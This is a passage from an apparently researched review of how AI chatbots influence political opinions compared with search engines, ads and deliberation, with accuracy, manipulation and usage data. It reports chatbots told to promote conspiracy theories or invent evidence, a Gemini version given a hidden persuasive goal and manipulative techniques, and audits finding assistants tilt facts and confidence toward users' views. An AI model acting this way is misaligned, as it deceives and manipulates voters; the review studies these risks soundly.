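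These one-sided questions did not detectably change attitudes. But with only 37 to 40 people per group, the comparison had a margin of error of about 0.3 points on a six-point scale, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The groups did differ when they then read two new articles, one on each side. Web searchers agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the other, and chatbot users 1.8 to 1.9 points more. Sharma and colleagues take this gap as a sign of polarization. This gap is weaker evidence than a change in stated views would be, though the balanced documents probably limited how far views could move.

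### Accurate texts, different opinions

Two people can learn the same amount and form different opinions because they may learn different facts. In the British trial, one true statement was that housing asylum seekers costs the UK more than £8 million a day, and another was that European migrants have recently paid more in taxes than they received in benefits. Learning either fact earns the same credit for knowledge, but the two may well move people's opinions on immigration in opposite directions. Differences in emphasis and tone can also lead readers to different opinions, even when the texts contain the same facts.

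In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. One group read summaries from Wikipedia. The others read summaries by GPT-4o, which was told to write as a historian and teacher, with a liberal framing, or with a conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

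| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. A difference of 0.10, or 0.14 standard deviations, is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step on the scale. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberal, moderate or conservative readers when each group was analyzed separately, but each group was much smaller than the full sample. The liberal framing moved all three groups, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

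This is good evidence that an accurate chatbot can change opinions relative to a standard reference work. The 0.10 difference could come from a liberal slant in GPT-4o, a conservative slant in Wikipedia, or both, so it doesn't show that Wikipedia is neutral. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so we don't know how far the Wikipedia texts moved people.

In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that the effects were modest and that famous events, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have produced none, because people already have firm views about them. People are less likely to have firm views about the Seattle strike or many ballot propositions. Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to write liberal-framed summaries of a range of similar events, but they measured the effect on readers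 for only two events and one model.

### The influence of search rankings

Researchers studied the political influence of search engines before today's chatbots existed. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Placing pages that favoured one candidate nearer the top of the search results shifted voting preferences by 20 percent or more.

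Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all*, repeated the method on three other topics, using data they collected in 2016. The 1,137 participants had no strong views on their topic and spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real web pages. Some saw the pages ordered from most to least favourable to one side, and others saw them in the reverse order. The number of people choosing the favoured side rose by 25 percent on artificial intelligence, 31 percent on fracking, and 18 percent on whether people are born gay.

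Those percentages are relative to the number who favoured that side at the start. On artificial intelligence, that number rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who saw a biased ranking, or from about 50 to 63 percent. The gain of 12.6 percentage points is half the headline figure, but still a big effect for a few minutes of reading.

The experiments show that a search company could sway undecided people with an extremely one-sided ranking, but not that Google's real rankings do this or that the effect would last through a week of other news. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can shift opinions increasingly far, so the effect of biased rankings could also build up over time. The same could be true of a chatbot with a consistent slant.

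An independent team tested whether the order of search results affects attitudes when the page is balanced overall. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021), 364 people with mild views on subjects such as zoos and bottled water saw ten results, half in favour and half against. In the most biased condition, the first five results were all on one side. Attitude change did not differ between more and less biased rankings.

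This result does not necessarily contradict Epstein's, because the main test measured only how far people moved, not in which direction. If a balanced page moves some people one point up and others one point down, and a biased page moves everyone one point up, the average distance is the same. When Draws and colleagues looked at direction, attitudes in the most biased condition rose by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale if the supporting pages came first and fell by 0.17 if the opposing pages did. They had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive. People also tended to adopt the view that most of the pages they clicked on supported. A high position probably matters mainly because it gets a page read.

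### When searching makes people believe false news

Even a search engine that nobody is manipulating can mislead people. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge recent news articles, which professional fact-checkers rated at the same time. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online raised the share who rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, an increase of 19 percent. The increase was about 7 points in three more experiments, including one run several months after the articles were published and one on COVID-19 news.

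In those three, people rated the same article before and after searching, so some may have changed their minds just from thinking about it again. But the changes were lopsided. In one of the three, 17.6 percent of people who had correctly called an article false switched to calling it true after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false. The first experiment, which compared randomly assigned groups, found a similar effect.

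In a fifth experiment, the researchers recorded the Google results that people saw. The increase in false beliefs was concentrated among those who got lower-quality results. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics with so few reliable pages that search engines fill the list with unreliable ones. A publisher can make this worse by using a distinctive phrase that leads searchers to other copies of its story.

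Searching can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, and their average credibility rating for the videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The effect of a search probably depends on what reliable material is available, so a single value of S won't describe all topics. Our voter would find official analyses and news coverage of a statewide proposition, but perhaps very little reliable information about a rumour that started that morning.

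Chatbots might do less harm than search in those cases. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, Kylan Rutherford of New York University describes a follow-up that compared Google with Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. Both increased belief in misinformation in data voids, but Perplexity did so at a much lower rate. For those stories, replacing Google with Perplexity would reduce harm even though the chatbot misled some people. Rutherford adds that the increase almost disappeared among people who used the AI effectively. This last result is weaker evidence about the tool, because people who use it well may be harder to fool in general.

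### AI summaries inside search results

Search engines gave direct answers before they used large language models. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested a biased answer box above biased search results. The number of people favouring the promoted candidate rose by 48.7 percent with the box and 44.1 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people with the box clicked on an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25 for people without it. A direct answer at the top of the page can make searching more like asking a chatbot, since people read fewer of the sources below.

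Many search engines now show AI-written summaries. Luettgau and colleagues describe the search condition in their trial as free of AI and acknowledge that most search engines have since added such features. Many chatbots now also search the web, which those in the trial typically did not. In a trial today, both groups might read text that a language model wrote using some of the same web pages.

Suppose that a chatbot conversation lowers support for a measure by 5 points and a plain list of links lowers it by 3, a true difference of 2 points. If half the people in the search group get an AI summary that has the same effect as the chatbot, the group's average effect becomes 4 points and the measured difference falls to 1. People in the chatbot group may also use search. Rutherford found that many Perplexity users double-checked their answers on Google. If a quarter of the chatbot group relied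 on the same search results instead, that group's average effect would be 4.75 points and the difference would shrink to 0.75. A near-zero result from such a trial could mean that the tools are equally persuasive, or that many people in both groups used much the same tool.

The overlap also varies by topic. According to Rutherford, Google has had a policy of omitting AI summaries from results in data voids and on subjects related to misinformation, although that policy is shifting. The search group might therefore see few summaries in a trial on false rumours but many in a trial on tax policy. Researchers who compared the two trials could mistake the effect of Google's policy for a difference between topics.

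AI summaries in search results spoil the comparison for some questions but not others. If a company wants to know what its assistant adds for our voter today, the right baseline is Google as she would find it, including any summaries. A legislator who wants to know what language models have added to political information altogether needs a search group that sees only plain links. Researchers can still create that condition by hiding the summaries, but fewer and fewer people search that way, so it increasingly reflects how people used to search.

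## Telling harmful influence from informative persuasion

Most trials of chatbots measure how far people's opinions move, whether the comparison group gets a placebo, an ad or a search engine. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is not enough to measure harm. Americans in the experiment named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. These effects were similar in size, but about nine in ten of the theories were false, so the chatbot mostly misinformed the first group and corrected the second. The first group also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger than the second group did, so users' impressions don't reveal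 the harm either.

The direction of a shift also matters for remedies. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28 percent less effective at correcting their economic misconceptions.

### Three tests

An accuracy test checks both the chatbot's claims and what people believe afterward. Researchers need transcripts, a reliable way to check facts, and factual questions that people answer before and after the conversation. Checking the claims alone is not enough. David Rand, a senior author of two large chatbot studies, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." For example, a chatbot could tell our California voter exactly what a measure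 would cost without mentioning what it would save.

A process test concerns how the chatbot changed her mind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which openly offers people facts and reasons to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. They consider manipulation harmful in itself, even when it fails, whereas marginal persuasive harm includes only harm from changed beliefs or behaviour. Researchers applying a process test need the chatbot's instructions as well as the transcripts, and must decide in advance what counts as manipulative.

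The remaining test concerns effects on other people. A voter may be happy with her new opinion and well informed about it, but also more hostile to those who disagree. She may stop voting or pass a false story on to her husband. Researchers have to measure such outcomes separately from opinions, preferably some weeks later.

### Accuracy in the persuasion trials

In their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web access to rate 466,769 claims made by chatbots. In a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate.

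The methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The March version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. Software that picked the most persuasive reply lowered open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

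These percentages understate the problem, because more persuasive chatbots also make more claims. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which about 0.9 (16 percent) were inaccurate. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained 22.1 claims, of which about 6.6 (29.7 percent) were inaccurate. These combinations were 1.7 times as persuasive but made about seven times as many inaccurate claims. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since training open models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate and had no detectable effect on persuasion.

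Lin and colleagues found that accuracy also depended on which side a chatbot supported. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots for the right-leaning candidates scored about 3 and 6 points lower than the chatbots for their opponents. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the two sides of the Massachusetts ballot measure. Vargiu and Nai note that the chatbots made inaccurate statements even though the researchers had told them to stay factual.

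Lin and colleagues found an even larger American gap, of about 49 points, in the opening replies of 12 other models, so the gap is not specific to one model. It could still reflect bias in the AI that checked the facts, but in a test on news articles, that AI's ratings were closer to the average of three professional fact-checkers' ratings than those ratings were to each other. A group of 801 Democrats and Republicans, split almost evenly, also tended to agree with the AI's verdicts on 80 of the chatbots' statements. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they had read the verdicts before responding.

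A gap like this matters even if both chatbots win the same number of votes. The votes cancel out, but the false beliefs don't.

### Whether false claims did the persuading

Inaccuracy and persuasion can rise together without one causing the other. According to an expert reaction from Science Media Centre Spain, neither Hackenburg's team nor Lin's claimed that inaccurate information is more persuasive. In the US election experiment, the less accurate chatbot, which supported Trump, had no obvious advantage. It raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 1.4 percentage points, while the chatbot for Harris raised her share by 2.1. But Harris and Trump differ in many ways besides the accuracy of their chatbots, so a referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* suggested deliberately adding or removing misinformation.

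Hackenburg and colleagues had tried something similar by telling one Llama model to fabricate information. The model was 0.7 points less persuasive with this instruction than when told to use facts and evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also compared all their experimental conditions and, after accounting for the total number of claims, found no evidence that inaccurate ones made a chatbot more persuasive.

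Costello and colleagues changed accuracy much more. When they told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories that were clearly false fell from 23 to 6 percent. Its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The instruction made no detectable difference when GPT-4o argued against the theories.

Some of that drop came from refusals. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model refused to argue for the theory and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64 percent of its earlier effect. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 60 percent of the drop and refusals for the rest. This split is approximate because the model may have refused mainly when the theory was hardest to defend.

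The two teams' results probably differ because their topics offered different amounts of true material to argue with. Someone arguing about a tax can find plenty of real facts on either side, so inventing more adds little. A false conspiracy theory has few real facts in its favour, and a truthful chatbot arguing for it soon runs out of them. On most ballot measures, false claims are probably more often a by-product of persuasion than its cause. They can still do harm. Our voter might have voted no without the chatbot's invented figure, but now she believes the figure and may repeat it.

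The truthful chatbot still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. It stressed suggestive facts and left out context, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". Fact-checking each claim would miss most of this harm, but checking what the person believes afterward would catch it.

Costello and colleagues also gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore prevent much of this harm, at least when the false claim is well known.

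How often a model used manipulative techniques was also a poor guide to how well it persuaded people. In a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Akbulut and colleagues gave two versions of Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told only one version to pursue it with techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of that version's replies contained at least one such technique, compared with 8.8 percent of the other's. The two versions did not differ detectably in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to agree to sign a petition.

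Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more. The model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting, so these correlations don't show which techniques work. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as having transparent goals. Both versions concealed theirs, which a count of techniques doesn't capture.

### Human deliberation as a standard

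*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge influence on questions that fact-checking cannot settle, such as whether people should support a carbon tax, without deciding which opinion is right. It compares the effects of chatbots with those of deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If this is a fair way to change minds, a chatbot that moves people in similar directions may be a fairly good influence too.

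Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and AI chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, which had no instructions to persuade them. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic before and after the conversation.

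The researchers compared each proposal's average change in support after a chatbot conversation with its average change in the original poll, where people deliberated. The two were positively correlated for proposals about both American politics (P = 0.02) and AI (P = 0.01). The travel group showed no detectable correlation, which suggests that discussing the topic produced the correlation. But the travel group was only a third as large, so a similar correlation would have been harder to detect.

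Deliberation brought opinions closer together, reducing their standard deviation by 0.13 points on a 10-point scale. But in the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points, although the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (P = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but did not detectably change with chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but did not test this.

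The researchers also raise several objections to their own standard. The organisers of a deliberative poll have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot might also do better than deliberation, for instance by telling people something important that the briefing materials omitted, and it would then score worse even though it was right.

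A more basic problem is that the benchmark compares results, although its appeal comes from the process of deliberation. A chatbot that invents a statistic will score well if the lie moves people in the same direction as deliberation did, so a good score doesn't show that a chatbot was honest. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar shifts don't imply similar mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the benchmark. The benchmark seems most useful for flagging conversations to review. If a chatbot moves people in the opposite direction from deliberation, especially on an issue that affects its developer's profits, somebody should read the transcripts.

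### Hostility, voting and what people pass on

The evidence on harm to other people is more reassuring, but there is less of it. Lin and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to vote, on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbots raised this stated likelihood by about 2.5 points among supporters of the candidate they argued for and did not detectably change it among opponents. Most people started at or near 100, so opponents' answers could have fallen a long way.

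Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory and say whether they would share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for it, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was clearly distinguishable from zero. People seem more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would limit how far a chatbot's falsehoods spread, but the study did not test this with published posts.

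Some chatbots reduce polarization. Marginal harm can be negative, so a full account has to include such benefits. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 people that compared chatbots that argued against participants' most polarized views with a chatbot that discussed a nonpolitical topic. The chatbots' arguments made participants' views less extreme. When the chatbot also acknowledged their position and asked questions, participants felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them.

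In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Relative to that group, affective polarization was 5.3 points lower among people who talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them, and 3.1 points lower among those who talked to one from their own party that disagreed.

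The 3.1-point reduction came mostly from people feeling colder toward their own party, which some people would not consider an improvement. The effects on affective polarization were no longer detectable after a month. As with the validating chatbot in Walter's experiment on Ukraine, the agreeable comparison chatbot may have increased polarization and made the benefit look larger.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding baseline. In the study, 527 Americans argued about politics, either with a chatbot or alone in an essay. Overall, the chatbots did not reduce affective polarization more than the essays did. Among people who defended their own views, support for democratic norms was lower after a chatbot conversation than after an essay. Only 58 people wrote essays, so these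 comparisons are imprecise.

These chatbots had instructions to disagree, to represent a party or to help people practise arguing. The models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment were closer to ordinary assistants and did not bring the parties closer together. The benefit therefore seems to depend on someone designing a chatbot for that purpose and persuading people to use it.

### One shift, three verdicts

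Suppose a pressure group runs an ad and puts a chatbot online, presenting it as a neutral voter guide. Each lowers support for a ballot measure by five points. The measure would actually cost $400 million a year. These numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Before | After the chatbot | After the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the measure (0–100) | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Typical estimate of the yearly cost | $200 million | $350 million | $900 million |
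| Share who know who is behind the message | – | 10% | 80% |
| Warmth toward the measure's supporters (0–100) | 60 | 60 | 56 |

Compared with no message, the chatbot's five-point shift is a benefit on the accuracy test, because the typical error about the cost falls from $200 million to $50 million. It is neither a benefit nor a harm on hostility, but it is a harm on the process test because the group deceived people about who was talking to them.

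If these voters would otherwise have seen the ad, the chatbot adds nothing to the shift in opinion, but it still changes the amount of harm. It reduces the typical error in their cost estimates from $500 million to $50 million and avoids the four-point loss of warmth, but it deceives far more of them about its source. If they would otherwise have read the official guide and estimated the cost at $390 million, the same chatbot would add harm on both accuracy and process. Researchers can report the result of each test, but it is a value judgement how much deception to accept for a better cost estimate.

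Researchers rarely apply these tests to the baseline. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the comparison group read cards that also argued for one side, but the researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the chatbot's replies. Hackenburg's and Lin's teams checked the chatbots' claims but not those in the ads, feeds and articles their participants would otherwise have seen. The experiments on online searches and on leaving Facebook suggest that those sources can mislead people too.

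Even after fact-checking both chatbots and ads, researchers would have to choose whether to compare the share of claims that are false or the number of false claims. If an attack ad makes three claims and two are false, its error rate is 67 percent, more than twice that of the most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments. But those chatbots made more than six inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with the ad's two. To find out which does more damage, researchers would have to ask people what they believe after seeing the ad or talking to the chatbot.

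## How people use chatbots for politics and what they are told

In most chatbot experiments, researchers arranged the conversation and paid people to have it. In ordinary life, a chatbot can inform or mislead only people who ask it about politics or come across politics while asking about something else. In the displacement formula, p is the share of people who have such conversations. Estimates from recent surveys range from 8 to about 20 percent, mostly because the surveys measure different things.

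### Why the usage figures differ

Pew Research Center has published two of the newest figures. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) covers the midterms, and *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) covers news of any kind. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) uses a similar news question. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) measures use for political information in the past week, and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports what registered voters planned to do. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives the Reuters Institute's 2026 figures for weekly news use worldwide. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in Britain just after the July 2024 general election.

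| Source | Place and date | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | US, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | UK, July 2024 | Chatbots as a source of political information in the past four weeks | 9% |
| The Decoder | Worldwide, 2026 | Using chatbots for news every week | 10% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | UK, July 2024 | Using chatbots to research current affairs and politics before the election | 13% |
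| Haner | US, August 2026 | Getting news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | US, May 2026 | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Verasight | US, June 2026 | Getting news from chatbots at least sometimes | 19% |
| Shin | US, October 2025 | Getting political information from a chatbot in the past week | about 20% |

The lowest and highest American figures are similar if we count only people who sought political information. Only a third of Shin's 20 percent said they had used a chatbot for that purpose. The rest had come across political information while doing something else, such as getting help with homework. Deliberate users were therefore about 7 percent of adults, close to Pew's 8 percent. The match is partly coincidence, because one survey covered a single week in a year without national elections and the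 other covered the run-up to the midterms.

Luettgau and colleagues got both the 9 and 13 percent figures from the same people. Someone who had consulted a chatbot once might reasonably not list it as a source of political information, but would still count as having used it to research politics. The researchers describe the 13 percent as voters who sought information relevant to their electoral choice. That may overstate the number who did, because the category also included current affairs, and a question about a war abroad may have nothing to do with a vote.

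The Reuters Institute's figure rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, but most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, so it is weak evidence about American voters. Haner reports a rise from 9 to 15 percent in the United States. Verasight's figure is higher than Pew's partly because Verasight asked only about news on phones, computers and tablets, while Pew counted people who don't get news on those devices as never using chatbots for news.

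People's plans to use chatbots are a weaker guide to actual use than their reports of using them. In May, 15 percent of registered voters expected to consult a chatbot about candidates, but in October only 8 percent of adults said they were consulting one about the elections. The samples differ, but people also seem to overestimate their interest, as they did when a survey asked about talking to a campaign's chatbot. Only 9 percent of voters undecided about Congress expected to use a chatbot. If undecided voters are the easiest to sway, the people a chatbot could influence most are also less likely to use one.

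Pew collected Haner's figures in August, though it published them on 7 December, and Van Green's survey ended on 18 October. Neither survey covers the last two weeks of the campaign, when many people look at their ballots for the first time, so the share who consulted a chatbot before voting may well have been higher than 8 percent.

Far more people read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of American adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. The share who often see them rose from 45 to 59 percent in a year. Since 62 percent of registered voters planned to use Google to learn about candidates, more of them may have read a language model's account of a candidate there than in a chatbot. However, these surveys did not measure how many of the summaries concerned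 politics. *Voters are using AI to fact check* gives a figure of one in five British adults for elections that included the Scottish one, but this combines chatbots with AI search, so it can't be compared with the 13 percent from 2024.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, of the 8 percent in Pew's October survey, 76 percent wanted candidates' positions and 71 percent wanted to check something they had heard or read. Forty percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, and 40 percent wanted practical information, such as where to vote. Asking for a polling place is unlikely to change anyone's opinion, so even 8 percent may be too high a value of p for persuasion.

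### What chatbots replace

Usage surveys provide much less information about d, the share of conversations that replace another source. Shin found that more than seven in ten Americans had got political information from traditional media in the past week, and about as many from social media. She concludes that chatbots coexist with older sources instead of replacing them, at least for now. This fairly describes the total audience, but a single survey can't show what people stopped using other sources for. For example, someone who still watches the evening news may have stopped looking up ballot measures on Google.

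The reasons people give for using chatbots suggest that chatbots both replace other sources and add to them. Fact-checking a television claim with a chatbot adds a conversation to the broadcast, but it may replace a web search or a visit to a fact-checker's site. Reuters Institute respondents most often used chatbots to ask follow-up questions about the news (42 percent), presumably about stories they had already seen. The 39 percent who said AI was faster than other ways of getting news seem more likely to have been replacing another source.

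Some conversations replace very little. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races with thin news coverage. Without a chatbot, they might have followed the party label or left those races blank. A conversation about a race for county assessor could therefore have a lower d than one about a Senate race, even for the same voter.

In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) found that Google users who saw an AI summary in March 2025 clicked through to other websites less often than users who did not. This wasn't a randomized comparison, and Google may show summaries mostly for questions that people can settle without clicking. The summary may also draw on the same pages it displaces, in which case the reader gets the same facts second-hand and loses context.

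Only 4 percent of Reuters Institute respondents always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19 percent for search engines. These are percentages of everyone surveyed, including the large majority who don't use chatbots for news, so they don't show that almost nobody clicks through, as The Decoder claims. If all the regular clickers were among the 10 percent who use chatbots for news weekly, about four in ten of those users would click through regularly. This is only a rough upper estimate, because the 4 and 10 percent figures cover different sets of countries.

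None of this measures d. Suppose p is 0.08 and, as in the earlier example of an assistant without instructions to persuade, a conversation moves people by 1 point, while the source it displaces would have moved them by 3. If the conversations replace nothing, chatbots add 0.08 points of persuasion across the population. If every conversation replaces another source, they subtract 0.16. Without better data on displacement, we can't tell whether such an assistant increases or reduces the total amount of persuasion. To measure displacement, researchers would need to follow what the same people read as they gain or lose access to a chatbot, which surveys of current habits don't do.

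### Answers that follow the user

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use an ordinary assistant, not one that a campaign has instructed to argue for one side. Two recent analyses of these assistants' answers appear to contradict each other.

*AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok by having language models pose as users with different political outlooks. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns without stating their ideology. Depending on the user, the chatbots changed how much they agreed, how much they validated the user, how confident they sounded about the same facts, and which news sources they recommended. In 60 to 90 percent of conversations, the chatbot's answers moved toward the user's initial view. This shift appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. Some conversations ended with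 the chatbot encouraging the user to act on their views in the real world.

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society to test how popular chatbots steer conversations. Every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled toward the centre-left. Burn-Murdoch says this held on average even when the chatbot knew the user's leanings.

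Both results can be true, because they use different reference points. Suppose opinions run from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right) and a chatbot would normally answer at −1. It moves to +2 for a conservative at +8 and to −4 for a liberal at −8. The two users get answers 6 points apart, which is pandering. But each answer is also much closer to the centre than the user's own opinion, so it pushes the user toward moderation.

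Which of these matters for added harm depends on what the conversation replaced. The chatbot is more moderate than the commentator at +9 whom the conservative might otherwise have watched, but more partisan than the official voter guide at 0 that he might otherwise have read. Neither analysis compares the conversation with what it replaced.

They also don't show that opinions changed. The audit had no human users. When people discussed policy with ordinary models in the *DeliberationBench* experiment, the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not detectably shrink, which counts somewhat against Burn-Murdoch's hope that chatbots are depolarising. But that experiment averaged over everyone, and he found the depolarising pull mainly among people with extreme views, who may have been too few to affect the average.

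The most troubling result in *AI Pandering* is about factual questions. The evidence on vaccine safety is the same for everyone, so a chatbot that sounds more certain of it with one user than with another is misleading at least one of them. Immigration policy is different, because people can reasonably want an answer that takes their values into account.

### When adapted advice distorts

Adapting an answer to the listener misleads only in some cases, which Egorov and Sonin (2026) model mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. In their model, an AI has more information than the user about a fact that affects the user's interests. Its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

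As a much simplified example, suppose a ballot measure would cost $400 million a year, and our California voter would like to hear that it costs $200 million. An AI that gives three quarters of the weight to the true figure and one quarter to the figure she prefers will tell her $350 million. A neighbour who opposes the measure and would like to hear $600 million gets an answer of $450 million. If both take their answers at face value, she underestimates the cost by $50 million, the neighbour overestimates it by the same amount, and they disagree by $100 million.

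If she knew the weights, she could work backwards from $350 million to the right figure. Egorov and Sonin find that in their full model this sophistication helps only partly. Users who expect the tilt can subtract the predictable part, but the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. If it would call the measure "moderately expensive" whether it cost $300 million or $500 million, she can't tell which is true even if she knows its motives. Greater sophistication can even make the AI's messages worse, although the user interprets them better.

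In Egorov and Sonin's model, distortion matters most when people's wishes and beliefs diverge, not, as one might expect, in an echo chamber where people already believe what they want to be true. Someone who supports the measure but suspects that it is expensive has a reason to hesitate, and a comforting answer can remove it. The same answer changes little for a supporter who already thinks the measure is cheap.

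In the model, people who already know more also get more informative and less tilted advice. If real chatbots behave this way, the harm would mainly affect people with little other information, and perhaps the minor races where voters say they find chatbots most useful.

This is a theory, and its conclusions depend on how much a real assistant's training rewards pleasing the user, but it suggests a better audit. The personas in *AI Pandering* had political outlooks in which preferences and beliefs presumably went together. Egorov and Sonin show that an auditor can work out how strongly the answers respond to the truth by varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately, even when the auditor can't change the truth. An auditor could start with a persona who wants a measure to pass but fears its cost.

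### Voting advice in 2026

Reporters have found that chatbots sometimes advise people on whom to vote for and sometimes decline to. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles asked Claude how to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who seemed likely to finish in the top two of the mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt did not.

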